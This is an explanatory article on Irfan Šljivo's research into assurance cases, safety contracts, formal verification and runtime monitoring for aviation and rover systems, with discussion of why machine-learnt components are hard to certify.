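# Irfan Šljivo on assurance cases for machine-learning-enabled aviation systems

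## Assurance cases and why machine learning is hard to certify in aircraft

Irfan Šljivo (most of his papers print the name as Sljivo) is a computer scientist who studies how engineers can use evidence to justify putting a safety-critical system into use. He works for the contractor KBR in the Robust Software Engineering group at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. He says in *Irfan Sljivo*, his profile in the Akademski imenik directory of Bosnian-Herzegovinian academics, that he took his first two degrees at the University of Sarajevo and wrote his master's thesis there on using several neural networks for voice recognition. He began doctoral studies at Mälardalen University in Sweden in 2012 and defended his thesis on safety contracts in 2018. These contracts state what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. He lists machine learning in safety-critical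 applications among his research interests.

How to certify machine learning for aircraft is an open problem. Aircraft makers want to use machine-learnt models, which are functions fitted to training data, for tasks such as recognising objects in a camera image. The established process for approving aircraft software was developed for programs that people write line by line from written requirements.

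### A small assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) ties the definition to a specific mission and operating environment, so a case for one use of a system does not automatically justify another. Users of assurance cases include offshore oil and gas companies, carmakers and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020).

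Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a separate symbol for each kind of statement. The diagram for an invented example, a controller that heats the cabin of a small passenger aeroplane, needs only seven symbols.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The cabin heating controller is acceptably safe in passenger service. |
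| Context | The written specification: hold the cabin between 18 and 27 °C. |
| Assumption | The specification is valid, because air in that range harms nobody. |
| Sub-claim 1 | The software meets the specification whenever the temperature sensor is accurate to within 1 °C. |
| Evidence for sub-claim 1 | Test results, and a mathematical proof about the program. |
| Sub-claim 2 | The sensor is accurate to within 1 °C in all the conditions the aeroplane will meet. |
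| Evidence for sub-claim 2 | Laboratory measurements of the sensor. |

A claim's context and assumptions are easy to overlook. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, Šljivo's colleagues at Ames, advise that a claim of software correctness should always include the specification as context and an explicit assumption that the specification is valid. They also ask for a justification of why the software matters to safety. At Ames, they developed AdvoCATE, a tool for building and maintaining assurance cases.

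Suppose the laboratory measured the sensor only between 10 and 30 °C, but the aeroplane spends winter nights outdoors at −30 °C. The measurements then support a narrower statement than sub-claim 2. The proof about the software is still sound, but it depends on the sensor being accurate, so the top claim is unsupported on cold mornings. The engineers can either measure the sensor again in a cold chamber or limit the top claim, and with it the permission to fly, to aeroplanes that start the day warm. The assumption could also fail separately. If 27 °C turned out to be dangerous for infants, the top claim would be false even if the software met its specification.

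Deciding how much a given gap should lower confidence is harder. *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, from the German research institute fortiss, uses "defeater" for anything that can reduce confidence in an argument, such as a software bug. In its example, a top claim rests on two sub-claims about hazards and is labeled 15/29, meaning that reviewers have ruled out 15 of 29 defeaters. The count alone doesn't distinguish trivial defeaters from fatal ones.

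Probabilities can distinguish them, if someone can provide honest estimates. If the heater's engineers put the chance that sub-claim 1 is false at 1 per cent and the chance that sub-claim 2 is false at 10 per cent, the chance that at least one is false is no more than 11 per cent, however the two are related. Doubts about the assumption, and about whether the two sub-claims together establish safety, add to that figure. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes the confidence that an argument provides from the confidence that a decision requires. Someone might accept 89 per cent confidence for a cabin heater, but nobody would accept it for the flight controls.

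### How aircraft systems gain approval

A manufacturer seeking certification first notifies the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of its intentions. For an aircraft under Part 25, the rules for large transport aeroplanes, the FAA then presents more than 1,500 safety criteria, according to Goodloe's *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*, a set of slides from NASA's Langley Research Center. The manufacturer may use its own approach and argue to the FAA that the result is safe, but the more familiar route is to follow guidelines that the industry and its regulators have already agreed on.

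Those guidelines start from the aircraft as a whole. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. They look for hazards, which aviation calls failure conditions. These are aircraft-level conditions, caused by failures, that can harm the aircraft or the people in it. Engineers then rank each one by the worst effect it could credibly have. An overheated cabin, for example, would be a minor condition, which the FAA describes as covering slight losses of safety margin, slight extra work for the crew and physical discomfort for passengers (given in Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*).

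The severity of a failure condition determines its quantitative safety objective and the development assurance level of the function. The objective is the highest acceptable average probability of the condition. For a minor condition it is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or one occurrence in a thousand hours, so a fleet that flew 100,000 hours a year could have a hundred overheated cabins in that time and still meet it. The development assurance level, from A (strictest) to E, determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the function. As the effects get worse, the permitted probability falls and the level becomes stricter.

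Engineers divide the objective among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can produce the failure condition. If the cabin overheats whenever either the sensor or the heating valve fails, the two probabilities roughly add, so allowing 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour for the sensor leaves 7 × 10⁻⁴ for the valve. If the system instead has two redundant sensors that fail independently, each with a probability of 10⁻² per hour, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴. These calculations work because physical parts wear and break at rates that manufacturers can measure over many copies.

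Software has no failure probability in the fault tree. Pai points out that the main guidelines for airborne software and programmable hardware deliberately avoid the idea. A program does not wear out. Any logic error is in every copy from the first day, and the same inputs produce the same wrong result each time. The guidelines therefore concentrate on finding and correcting mistakes during development, and the assurance level determines how much of that work the developers must do.

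Much of certification consists of tracing. Developers refine a safety requirement into a software requirement, then a design and finally code, and at every step they have to show what each piece derives from. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* says that an "actionable specification" makes this possible, meaning one precise enough for an engineer to work out what counts as wrong behaviour. Goodloe defines a system S as correct if, whenever it runs with a starting condition ψ true, it finishes in a state where a requirement φ is true.

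Tests then check the code against its requirements, and a coverage measure shows how much of the code the tests have run. For the most critical software, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the code releases a thrust reverser only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle, three tests are enough. One makes both conditions true, one makes only the first false, and one makes only the second false. If tests drawn from the requirements never run some of the code, either a requirement is missing or the program contains a function that no requirement calls for.

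### What changes with a machine-learnt model

Goodloe describes a program that identifies birds in photographs. Its developers may have gigabytes of examples, but nobody can define a picture of a hummingbird in terms of pixels. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the examples, so the examples take the place of much of the specification. Engineers can still specify requirements such as the accuracy the model must reach and its operational design domain, the range of conditions and inputs for which it is meant to work. But they lack the detailed requirements that would connect these to the code and let a reviewer check the code against them.

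The source code of a neural network is little help in certifying it. A network runs much the same multiplications and additions whether it sorts birds or reads runway signs, and the difference lies in numbers that no person chose. Engineers at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace wrote in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) that nothing in the source code of a learning-enabled component traces back to design intent.

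Code coverage fails for a related reason. A neural network's code has few branches, so a single photograph can exercise nearly all of it. Some researchers count activated neurons instead of lines, but Goodloe considers full coverage on that measure easy to get and not very meaningful. A detector could reach full neuron coverage and still misread signs in the rain.

There are exceptions. Engineers knew how to build collision-avoidance systems before they tried neural networks, so, as Goodloe notes, they can write actionable specifications for the learnt version, ACAS Xu, and test against them. Even an image classifier can have a partial specification. One popular form requires the network N to give the same answer for any input x within a small distance δ of a reference image x₀, that is, N(x) = N(x₀). Tools can check this, but a network that calls a stop sign a tree still passes if it gives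 the same wrong answer under every small disturbance. For perception, where the case for machine learning is strongest, a large set of examples remains the only full statement of what the system should do.

Then there is the manner of failing. Pai considers a static model, one that stops learning before it enters service. Identical inputs always produce identical outputs, so the model is permanently right about some inputs and permanently wrong about others. A probability of failure can still be defined, but the chance in it comes from the surroundings:

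P(failure) = Σₓ e(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Consider a sign detector that errs only when the sun is low behind the sign. At an airport where one image in a thousand looks like that, its failure probability is 10⁻³ per image. At an airport where the main taxiway faces the sunset, the same model's failure probability might be 10⁻². Errors also tend to occur in consecutive frames, because the sun is still behind the sign in the next one. A second copy of the detector makes the same mistake on the same image, so the two failure probabilities can't be multiplied as they were for two independent sensors.

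Ordinary software is also deterministic, yet it is not assigned a failure probability. Pai treats learnt models differently because their errors are different. In a conventional program, a wrong output reveals a mistake that someone can find and fix. A learnt model is expected to be wrong on some inputs it has never seen, even after careful development. Pai treats this as insufficient performance with a long-run frequency and includes it in the fault tree, which he acknowledges departs from recommended practice. He also expects regulators to require a quantitative objective for machine-learnt components as well as an assurance level, and European guidance is already moving in that direction. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but P(x) is a weakness because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of scene will occur in service.

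Testing alone will not provide enough evidence of safety for serious hazards. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻³ per hour takes about 3,000 failure-free hours in conditions that represent real service, which is feasible. For catastrophic conditions on large airliners, the objective is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would take about three billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also hold that testing is insufficient on its own, and that conventional assurance depends on a near-complete understanding of how the system behaves. Engineers do not have that understanding of large neural networks.

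Engineers at Collins Aerospace proposed surrounding the learnt component with a run-time assurance architecture, in which other parts of the system guard against its unsafe behaviour. This can work where a conventional program can recognise the danger. A monitor can check whether an aircraft has left its permitted area, to use Goodloe's example, but not whether a classifier has correctly identified a Persian cat.

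### Šljivo's work and his colleagues'

Šljivo has written mainly about the assurance argument and its evidence, and much less about learnt models. A computer-science bibliography, *Irfan Sljivo*, lists 22 publications between 2012 and 2023, and none has machine learning in its title. Mälardalen University's *Publications* lists his research on safety contracts, much of it written with Barbara Gallina, Jan Carlson and Hans Hansson. At NASA, he and six co-authors wrote a 2021 study that brought formal verification, the mathematical checking of a design or program, into the assurance case of an inspection rover. He returned to that subject in a 2023 paper. The 2024 paper with Mavridou, of which he is first author, covers assurance cases that engineers re-evaluate with data from operation, and it also used rovers as its test case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance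 Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites another joint work, a 2023 report for the US Air Force on quantifiable assurance cases by Denney, Lee, Pai and Šljivo.

Šljivo's colleagues did most of the work on aircraft. Denney and Pai created AdvoCATE. In 2015, while Šljivo was still a doctoral student in Sweden, they and Ibrahim Habli were writing about safety cases that change during operation, and Denney and Pai (2024) later applied the idea to an aircraft that taxis by itself. Pai alone developed the method for deriving a learnt model's required performance from an aircraft's safety objectives. Šljivo's own research began with a more commercial concern, the rising cost of certification, and with the question of how much of a component's safety argument could be reused when the component was moved to another system.

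## Safety contracts and reusable safety arguments, 2012–2020

Certification accounts for 25 to 75 per cent of the cost of developing a safety-critical system, according to an estimate that Šljivo (2018) cites in his doctoral thesis, *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*. For the most critical software, verification evidence can cost up to 1,000 US dollars per line of code. Reusing a component that already has a safety case could reduce these costs. The code moves to the new system unchanged, but the developers wrote the safety case for the old system, which may have had more accurate sensors, slower machinery and fewer bystanders.

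Standards already allow this kind of reuse. In aviation, the supplier of a "reusable software component" can meet some of the software standard's requirements and leave the rest to the company that builds the component into an aircraft system. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier develop a part without knowing the vehicle, provided the supplier records assumptions about the vehicle and the carmaker later confirms them. Šljivo found that the standard gives little detail on how to do this. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, argue that developers of safety-critical systems can't benefit fully from reusing code unless they reuse the evidence with it.

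### Strong and weak contracts

An ordinary contract is a single pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees, which is awkward for a component meant for many systems. Adding assumptions to A lets the supplier guarantee more, but fewer systems will satisfy them all.

Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Strong and Weak Contract Formalism for Third-Party Component Reuse* (2013), split the assumptions in two. Strong assumptions must hold wherever anyone uses the component. Weak assumptions need to hold only in some systems, and where they do, the component offers further guarantees. The full contract has the form

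(A, G, {(B₁, H₁), …, (Bₙ, Hₙ)})

where A and G are the strong assumptions and guarantees, and each B is a weak assumption with its own guarantee H. A component satisfies the contract if

A ⇒ G, and (A ∧ Bᵢ) ⇒ Hᵢ for every i.

Their example is an aircraft's wheel brake, which receives two signals from the brake pedal. The strong assumption is that the two signals are equal, because the redundancy makes no sense otherwise. A weak assumption is that the software runs on platform x and was compiled with compiler y. The matching guarantee is that the brake line responds within 10 milliseconds of a change at the pedal. An aircraft maker that uses a different compiler may still use the brake, but must work out the response time again.

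In the thesis, Šljivo adds that every weak assumption must be compatible with at least one system that meets the strong ones, since otherwise its guarantee could never apply. He also addresses the case where two weak assumptions contradict each other, for instance by naming different compilers, so that a checking tool that requires both rejects every system. One remedy is to replace the assumption-guarantee pair (B, H) with (true, B ⇒ H). "If the compiler is y, the delay is at most 10 milliseconds" is true of the brake on any aircraft. But it doesn't limit the delay on an aircraft with another compiler, so engineers still have to find out which weak assumptions hold before they reuse the evidence.

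### From failure analysis to argument

In 2014 Šljivo and his supervisors wrote rules for generating parts of a safety argument from contracts, and tried them on a truck's fuel gauge. The next year Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis*, showed how to derive the contracts from an analysis of failures. In a 2017 journal paper, Šljivo, Gallina and three co-authors tested the method on a wheel loader.

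An analyst first writes rules for each component that state which failure appears at its output when a given failure arrives at its input. A signal might be missing, early, late, present when it shouldn't be, or wrong, and a wrong value can be coarse (outside the permitted range) or subtle. The thesis uses the example of an estimator that converts a sensor reading and then filters it. The filter removes coarse errors but can't correct for a missing reading. A tool uses the rules for the converter and the filter to calculate that, for the whole estimator, coarse errors at the input cause no failure at the output and a missing input causes a missing output.

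The analyst then turns these results into contracts:

- A strong contract with no assumptions guarantees that the estimator removes coarse errors.
- Another strong contract assumes that inputs fail only by being missing or coarsely wrong, and guarantees that the output can fail only by being missing.
- A weak contract assumes that no input is missing, and guarantees that the output is not missing either.

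The last one is weak because some systems can tolerate a gap. For example, a fuel gauge that goes blank is safer than one that shows too much fuel.

The developers attach evidence to each contract, such as test results or the failure analysis report. When another company builds the component into a system, a contract checker called OCRA tests whether the system meets the strong assumptions and which weak ones it meets. A second program writes an argument fragment for each contract that holds. The top claim is that the component satisfies the contract "with sufficient confidence", and up to three claims support it: the surroundings meet the assumptions, the contract is sufficiently complete, and, for a component made of smaller parts, the contracts of the parts together imply the contract of the whole. Where an assumption depends on another component, the program links to the claim about that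 component's contract. It stores the result as a GSN diagram, like the cabin heater's argument, and engineers complete it by hand.

### One component in two wheel loaders

Šljivo tried this on software that lifts the arm of a wheel loader to a preset position when the driver presses a button, an example based on a demonstrator from Volvo Construction Equipment. The arm might move unintentionally, or a high-pressure leak might spray oil onto a hot surface and start a fire. He derived six safety requirements and wrote three strong and three weak contracts to meet them. He then placed the component in two vehicles from the same product line.

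| | Giant loader | Small loader |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | Closed construction sites | Often outside construction sites |
| Time to raise a full load | About 10 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Speed above which the function switches off | 20 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Permitted setting of the safety timer | 10 to 12 seconds | 5 to 6 seconds |
| Accuracy of the stopping position | Not a safety matter | Within 0.04 radians |
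| Safety requirements in the argument | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The speed limit and the timer belong to strong contracts, so their claims appear in both arguments with different settings. The timer is meant to detect leaks, which make the arm rise slowly or never reach its position.

A weak contract covers stopping accuracy. It assumes that the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, that the hydraulics add an error of 0.01 radians, and that the stored target position is correct. If the software's command is accurate to 0.01 radians, the total error is at most 0.04 radians, or a little over two degrees. The small loader has a better sensor and a code that detects corruption of the stored position, so the assumptions hold and the safety argument includes the accuracy claim with its test results. The giant loader's hydraulics are not accurate enough, but its work doesn't need such precision. Stopping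 accuracy is therefore a quality requirement for that loader, and the safety argument omits the claim.

The study showed that contract checks can select the evidence that belongs in each argument. Šljivo acknowledges that the test was easy in one respect. He defined the two target vehicles while designing the component, so his assumptions fitted them better than a real supplier's would. He also worked from specifications, without the vehicles' code. Neither of the two case studies in the thesis measured how much time or money the method saves.

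### Arguing for an architecture

A safety argument also has to justify how engineers arranged the parts. The aircraft brake's control unit, for example, has two redundant channels, each with its own monitor. A switch uses the first channel unless that channel's monitor reports a fault, and then uses the second. In the contract Sljivo and colleagues wrote for the unit, the output is valid if at least one channel is valid. To justify this arrangement, engineers must show that each part's assumptions are met, either by the other parts or by what the whole unit assumes about its surroundings. They must also show that the parts' guarantees together imply the unit's guarantee.

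The second case study in the thesis applied this reasoning to the complete arm controller of the small loader. The lifting software passes on any error in the arm's angle, so its weak contracts require a correct angle. The designers therefore installed two angle sensors and a monitor that compares their readings with each other and with earlier data. If the monitor finds errors in both, it sends no angle. Šljivo concluded from the failure analysis that wrong values would not reach the hydraulics, but that an unwanted command still could unless the rest of the vehicle prevented it. The argument shows where the design depends on the monitor, so a reviewer can question that dependence. For instance, a reviewer could ask what happens if both sensors freeze at the same plausible angle, since their readings would then agree with each other and with the earlier data.

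Engineers reuse architectural design patterns as well as single components. Such a pattern is a standard arrangement of parts that solves a recurring problem, such as surviving the failure of a sensor. Šljivo addressed how to assure these patterns in *Guiding assurance of architectural design patterns for critical applications*, a journal paper with Garazi Juez Uriagereka, Stefano Puri and Barbara Gallina that Mälardalen University lists under March 2020. By the reasoning in the thesis, engineers who cite a well-known pattern to justify a design would also have to show that the new system meets the pattern's assumptions and that the parts they chose provide the guarantees the pattern needs.

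### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The checker compares written contracts with one another, so it can't find a condition that is missing from all of them. For the aircraft brake, Šljivo and colleagues explain that the 10-millisecond response holds for a particular platform, compiler and compiler configuration, but the contract they print names only the platform and the compiler. An aircraft maker could use the same compiler with different optimisation settings and pass the check, even though the response time in the argument might then be wrong.

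The checker also cannot be used to determine whether a contract means the same as its requirement. One requirement for the loaders is that the lifting software must enter a safe state if a movement takes longer than the maximum raising time, which is about 10 seconds on the giant loader. The timer's contract allows up to 12 seconds. The margin is sensible because a timer without one might stop an arm that is working properly, but read literally, the contract is weaker than the requirement. Šljivo's arguments include a separate claim that each contract expresses its requirement correctly, supported by human inspection.

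In *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems* (2015), Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues acknowledge the "inevitable incompleteness" of safety contracts. They derived contracts from fault trees and then checked the contracts against the trees. This check catches causes of failure that are in the tree but missing from the contracts, but not causes that the analysts left out of the tree.

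The thesis treats a contract's completeness as a separate claim, so reviewers can see where doubt remains. A contract is sufficiently complete if it is acceptably unlikely that a missing property would make it invalid, and most of the evidence for this has to come from outside the contract check. That evidence can be thin. In the second wheel-loader study, all three weak contracts for the lifting software rely on the report of the failure analysis that produced them, so anything the analyst overlooked would be missing from both the contract and its evidence. Šljivo adds an argument for trusting the analysis, and accepts that the generated fragments are only as sound as the analysis itself, which is largely manual.

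Šljivo's most useful remedy deals with failures that analysts leave out, a difficulty that arose in the same study. The analysis of the lifting software covers three kinds of failure on four of its inputs and two kinds on the fifth. Counting the case of no failure, that makes 4⁴ × 3 = 768 combinations. Adding early and late signals to every input would raise the number to 6⁴ × 5 = 6,480. Analysts can cover many combinations with one rule, but they will inevitably skip some kinds of failure. The usual convention is to assume that a component passes on unchanged any failure the rules don't mention, but a late angle reading might turn into a wrong command to the arm. Šljivo instead states, as a strong assumption, which failures the analyst considered. If the new system can produce a late reading, the check fails and the analyst has to extend the analysis.

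This makes one common kind of unstated assumption explicit. It works because there are few inputs and engineers can list the ways each can fail. A machine-learnt model's operational design domain is also an assumption about inputs, but listing everything that could go wrong in a camera image is much harder.

Critics of automatic generation say that it discourages engineers from thinking critically about safety. Šljivo replies that the system engineer who writes the contracts now does that thinking, and that an assurance engineer still has to review them. This is fair, but it makes the quality of the argument depend heavily on someone whose main job is to design the system.

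Engineers can't settle some assumptions before a system enters service. Cars that drive in a platoon and coordinate by radio, for example, will meet partners and conditions that nobody could test in advance. In the thesis, Šljivo describes early work on marking the contracts that need evidence from operation. A "runtime manager" in each vehicle would check these contracts and collect that evidence.

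## Formal proofs and live data as evidence at NASA, 2020–2024

The contract checker in Šljivo's thesis could select evidence for a safety argument, but engineers had to produce that evidence by other means. At Ames he joined a group that builds verification tools. Each tool can prove something about one part of a design, and the group wanted to use such proofs in a single argument about a whole vehicle.

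### What AdvoCATE holds

AdvoCATE keeps an argument together with the material that supports it. *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (Denney, 2024) shows separate logs for hazards, requirements and evidence alongside the GSN diagrams. Engineers first describe the system's parts and functions and how each can fail. They record the resulting hazards in the hazard log, and AdvoCATE draws a bow-tie diagram for each one, with the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its harmful consequences on the right. Engineers then add barriers on the left to prevent the hazard and on the right to limit the harm if it happens anyway.

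Engineers can also use the diagrams to calculate the chance of a dangerous encounter. Suppose a drone flies along a corridor that another aircraft enters once in 100 flights. Avoidance guided by ground radar fails once in 100 attempts, and so does a radio warning. The chance of a dangerous encounter is then 10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per flight. This calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, as Denney notes. If the person giving the radio warning relies on the same radar, one radar failure disables both barriers and the chance is closer to 10⁻⁴.

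Ames wrote safety cases of this type for drone flights beyond the operator's sight in Alaska and California. According to Denney, one of them covered the first such flight that the FAA approved in US national airspace. In *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, Brat names Šljivo, Denney and Pai as the researchers on AdvoCATE and dynamic safety cases, and lists Boeing and the FAA among AdvoCATE's users.

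### Three requirements for an inspection rover

In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (2021), Bourbouh, Farrell, Šljivo and colleagues tried to combine several verification tools in one assurance case. Their example was an invented rover that explores a square grid indoors, drives to every spot hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary. A vision system finds the obstacles and an infrared sensor finds the hot spots. One program chooses the hottest spot not yet visited, and another plans the route.

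The team identified 25 hazards. The two most general were losing the rover and ending the inspection before it had visited every hot spot. To prevent them, the team set three requirements for the whole rover and divided these into more detailed ones for its components, for a total of 28.

They wrote the requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts a restricted form of English and translates it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true over time. "Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0" becomes H(battery > 0), where H means "at every step so far". The translation can reveal ambiguities. One requirement makes the charging station the next destination whenever the recharge flag "is set to true", and FRET's version is

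H((recharge ∧ (Y ¬recharge ∨ FTP)) ⇒ goal = chargePosition)

where Y means "at the previous step" and FTP means "this is the first step". The formula applies only at the moment the flag turns on. If the flag stayed on and the rover chose a hot spot one step later, it would still satisfy the formula. Only a person can decide whether that is acceptable. Bourbouh and colleagues found that many requirements looked simple in ordinary English but raised questions when they tried to state them exactly, and that FRET's explanations and simulations helped to settle the meaning.

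The next tool, CoCoSim, works on designs drawn in the engineering program Simulink. It attaches a contract to each component, much like the safety contracts in Šljivo's thesis. The program Kind2 then tries to prove that the component contracts together imply a requirement on the whole rover. For the route planner, the team used Event-B, a method for describing a system in terms of sets and proving statements about it with some human help.

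| Requirement | What the team proved | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| The rover never runs out of battery | The requirement follows from the contracts of two components. Kind2 needed less than 20 seconds. | Whether the real battery behaves as the contracts assume |
| The rover never hits an obstacle | The planner never produces a route through a known obstacle (Event-B). | Whether the vision system finds every obstacle, since the team had no model of it |
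| The rover visits every reachable hot spot | This is true on a 3 × 3 grid (Kind2 took minutes) and a 4 × 4 grid (hours). | Larger grids, on which Kind2 had not finished after several days |

Kind2 has difficulty with larger grids because the number of possible situations grows quickly. The visited cells alone can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns on a 3 × 3 grid, 65,536 on a 4 × 4 grid and more than 33 million on a 5 × 5 grid. Event-B avoids this by reasoning about sets of locations without listing them. Bourbouh and colleagues used it to prove some properties on which Kind2 had timed out. They did not extend the proof about visiting every hot spot with Event-B, so a safety case for a 10 × 10 room would need other evidence for that claim.

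AdvoCATE generated the outline of the overall argument from the hazards, requirements and results, and the team completed it. Four main points support the claim about the battery: the formula expresses the original requirement, CoCoSim's results are trustworthy, the versions of the design in the different tools agree, and the proof is valid for this design. Where there was no automatic check, reviewers compared the versions by hand. Manual comparison is slow, and a small change to one version could invalidate it, but it lets engineers combine tools that have no common mathematical language.

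The choice of tools also changed the rover's design. The designers numbered the grid cells instead of giving them coordinates, and added the remaining battery charge as an output so that Kind2 could analyze it. Such changes take much less work early in a project than later.

The team verified no machine-learnt components. The planner is a search algorithm, and the program that chooses the destination compares temperatures. A designer would be most likely to use a neural network in the vision system, for which the team had no model.

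### Showing that a proof applies

Bourbouh and colleagues admitted that they had combined the results largely ad hoc, with close cooperation between experts in assurance and experts in each tool. In 2023 Šljivo, Denney and Jonathan Menzies, another KBR employee at Ames, published a more systematic method.

A formal proof applies to a model of a system and depends on assumptions. To use it in a safety argument, engineers also have to show that the model matches the system, that the assumptions hold for the system, and that the verification tool is sound. Each of these can fail separately. For example, an engineer might run a sound tool on an old version of the design and attach the result to the current one.

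The method treats a verification tool much as Šljivo's thesis treated an aircraft brake. Someone who knows the tool writes down its inputs and outputs, what it assumes about the inputs and what it guarantees about the outputs. These statements have blanks for the particular design and property, which show other engineers what to supply when they use the tool. The supporting software helps check that each use meets the assumptions and that the guarantees hold. It also fills in an argument template, which engineers can adapt beforehand, so each use produces its own piece of the assurance case. The method mainly helps people who are not experts in the tool and might not know its limits.

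Šljivo, Denney and Menzies demonstrated the method on two formal tools that check neural networks for aircraft. Of Šljivo's own research, this work comes closest to the certification of machine-learned components.

Such tools can provide different kinds of evidence. Kouvaros and co-authors applied a verifier called Venus to a neural network trained to help aircraft land at airports without a control tower. Venus looks for the conditions under which the network is robust to small changes in its input, or produces a counterexample. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* describes a toolkit that searches simulated runway scenes for failures of an experimental Boeing system and then helps engineers retrain the network.

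Under the 2023 method, a specification for a robustness verifier might assume that the input file contains the exact network that will fly, and guarantee that the verifier's answer holds for every image within a stated distance of a given one. A tool that searches simulations could not guarantee that much, because scenes it never tried could still cause a failure. Writing down both guarantees makes it harder for an engineer to present a search that found no failures as a proof. The engineer still needs a separate argument that robustness prevents the hazard in question.

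Other researchers have since automated more of the work. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a method that generates formal statements from structured requirements, checks them with several verification tools and inserts the results into an assurance case. In a comparison with earlier systems, the paper credits AdvoCATE with helping engineers turn informal claims into properties that tools can check, but not with structuring the requirements beforehand. In the rover study, FRET structured the requirements.

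### Monitoring rovers from the ground

According to Bourbouh and colleagues, everything in the inspection rover depended on accurate position information, which they could not formally verify. They suggested turning formal requirements into monitors that run during operation. In 2024 Šljivo and colleagues did this with a real rover, using an error in its position as their main example.

The rover belongs to Troupe, an Ames project to build a fleet of rovers that map an area together. Each rover maps part of the area from camera images and shares its map with the others, so a rover that is wrong about its own position could also mislead the rest. Šljivo also co-authored a separate 2024 paper, led by Benz, on the fleet as a whole.

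The rover's position comes from a noisy radio sensor. A Kalman filter, which combines successive readings into a better estimate, removes much of the noise, but a few very large errors can make it diverge. The designers therefore added two controls. One compares each reading with fixed limits, and the other checks for changes in position that are impossible given the rover's speed and heading. The designers initially estimated that each control would stop 99 per cent of the large errors. The risk of a collision depends on how many the controls actually stop, so the estimate is worth checking in operation.

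The data reach the ground in five steps:

1. Engineers use the bow-tie diagram to choose quantities that affect the risk, such as the number of position errors detected.
2. They write the related requirements in FRET. One is that if the quality of the position signal becomes critical, it must recover to the next level within one second.
3. Two sets of tools, Ogma with Copilot and R2U2, turn the requirements into monitoring programs.
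4. The monitors run on the rover, where they read the messages that pass between its other programs and publish their results.
5. The rover transmits the results to the ground station, where software called Cosmos displays them.

Šljivo and colleagues left the automatic connection from Cosmos to AdvoCATE for future work. In their study, a person would still have to read the operator's screen, decide whether a claim was in doubt and change the assurance case.

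The experimenters tested the monitors on one rover. They left it still on a table for a minute, then moved it around, including off the table and back. The Copilot monitor correctly counted violations when the position and speed estimates became implausible. The signal quality dropped below its best level at times but never became low or critical after start-up. The test therefore showed that the monitors and the display work, but it barely tested the one-second recovery requirement. R2U2 also ran only once a second, which is too infrequent to time a one-second limit precisely.

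The operators cannot check the 99 per cent estimate from the display alone, because it counts only the large errors that the control catches. If the control catches 99, the screen shows 99 whether there were 100 errors or 200. To find out how many it missed, the operators would need an independent record of the rover's true position, for instance from a camera above the test area.

Šljivo and colleagues describe no machine-learnt component in Troupe, and their monitors check quantities such as position, speed and signal quality. Šljivo later wrote *Robust Software Engineering at NASA Ames Research Center* with Hulse, Irshad and colleagues (2025), a presentation of the group's research to the company Rigetti Computing in July 2025. Denney and Pai wrote the latest paper on AdvoCATE without him. It marks the tool's fourteenth year and appears in AIAA's *Systems Engineering* (2026), a volume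 of conference papers.

### Claims that change during a taxi run

Some of Šljivo's colleagues had already worked on the missing connection between live data and claims. In the talk *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) presented a way to update an assurance case during and between missions. They described this as ongoing work. Šljivo was not a co-author.

Their main example is an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network that examines images from a camera on the wing. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and how far its heading is off, and a conventional controller steers accordingly. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) report in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* that the network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres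 of the centreline.

Asaadi and colleagues repeatedly recalculate the probability of that claim as the aircraft moves. Their statistical model, built from flight-simulator data, combines the current image, the network's estimates and the aircraft's earlier positions. When a monitor detects an image unlike those in the network's training data, the model no longer treats that image as good evidence of the aircraft's position.

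The model divides the possible positions into nine intervals, seven of which lie within the 2-metre limit. Asaadi and colleagues say that unfamiliar data lead the model to treat all nine as equally likely. The calculated probability of being within the limit is then 7/9, or about 78 per cent, even though the model has almost no information about the aircraft's position. Any threshold for stopping the aircraft would have to be well above 78 per cent.

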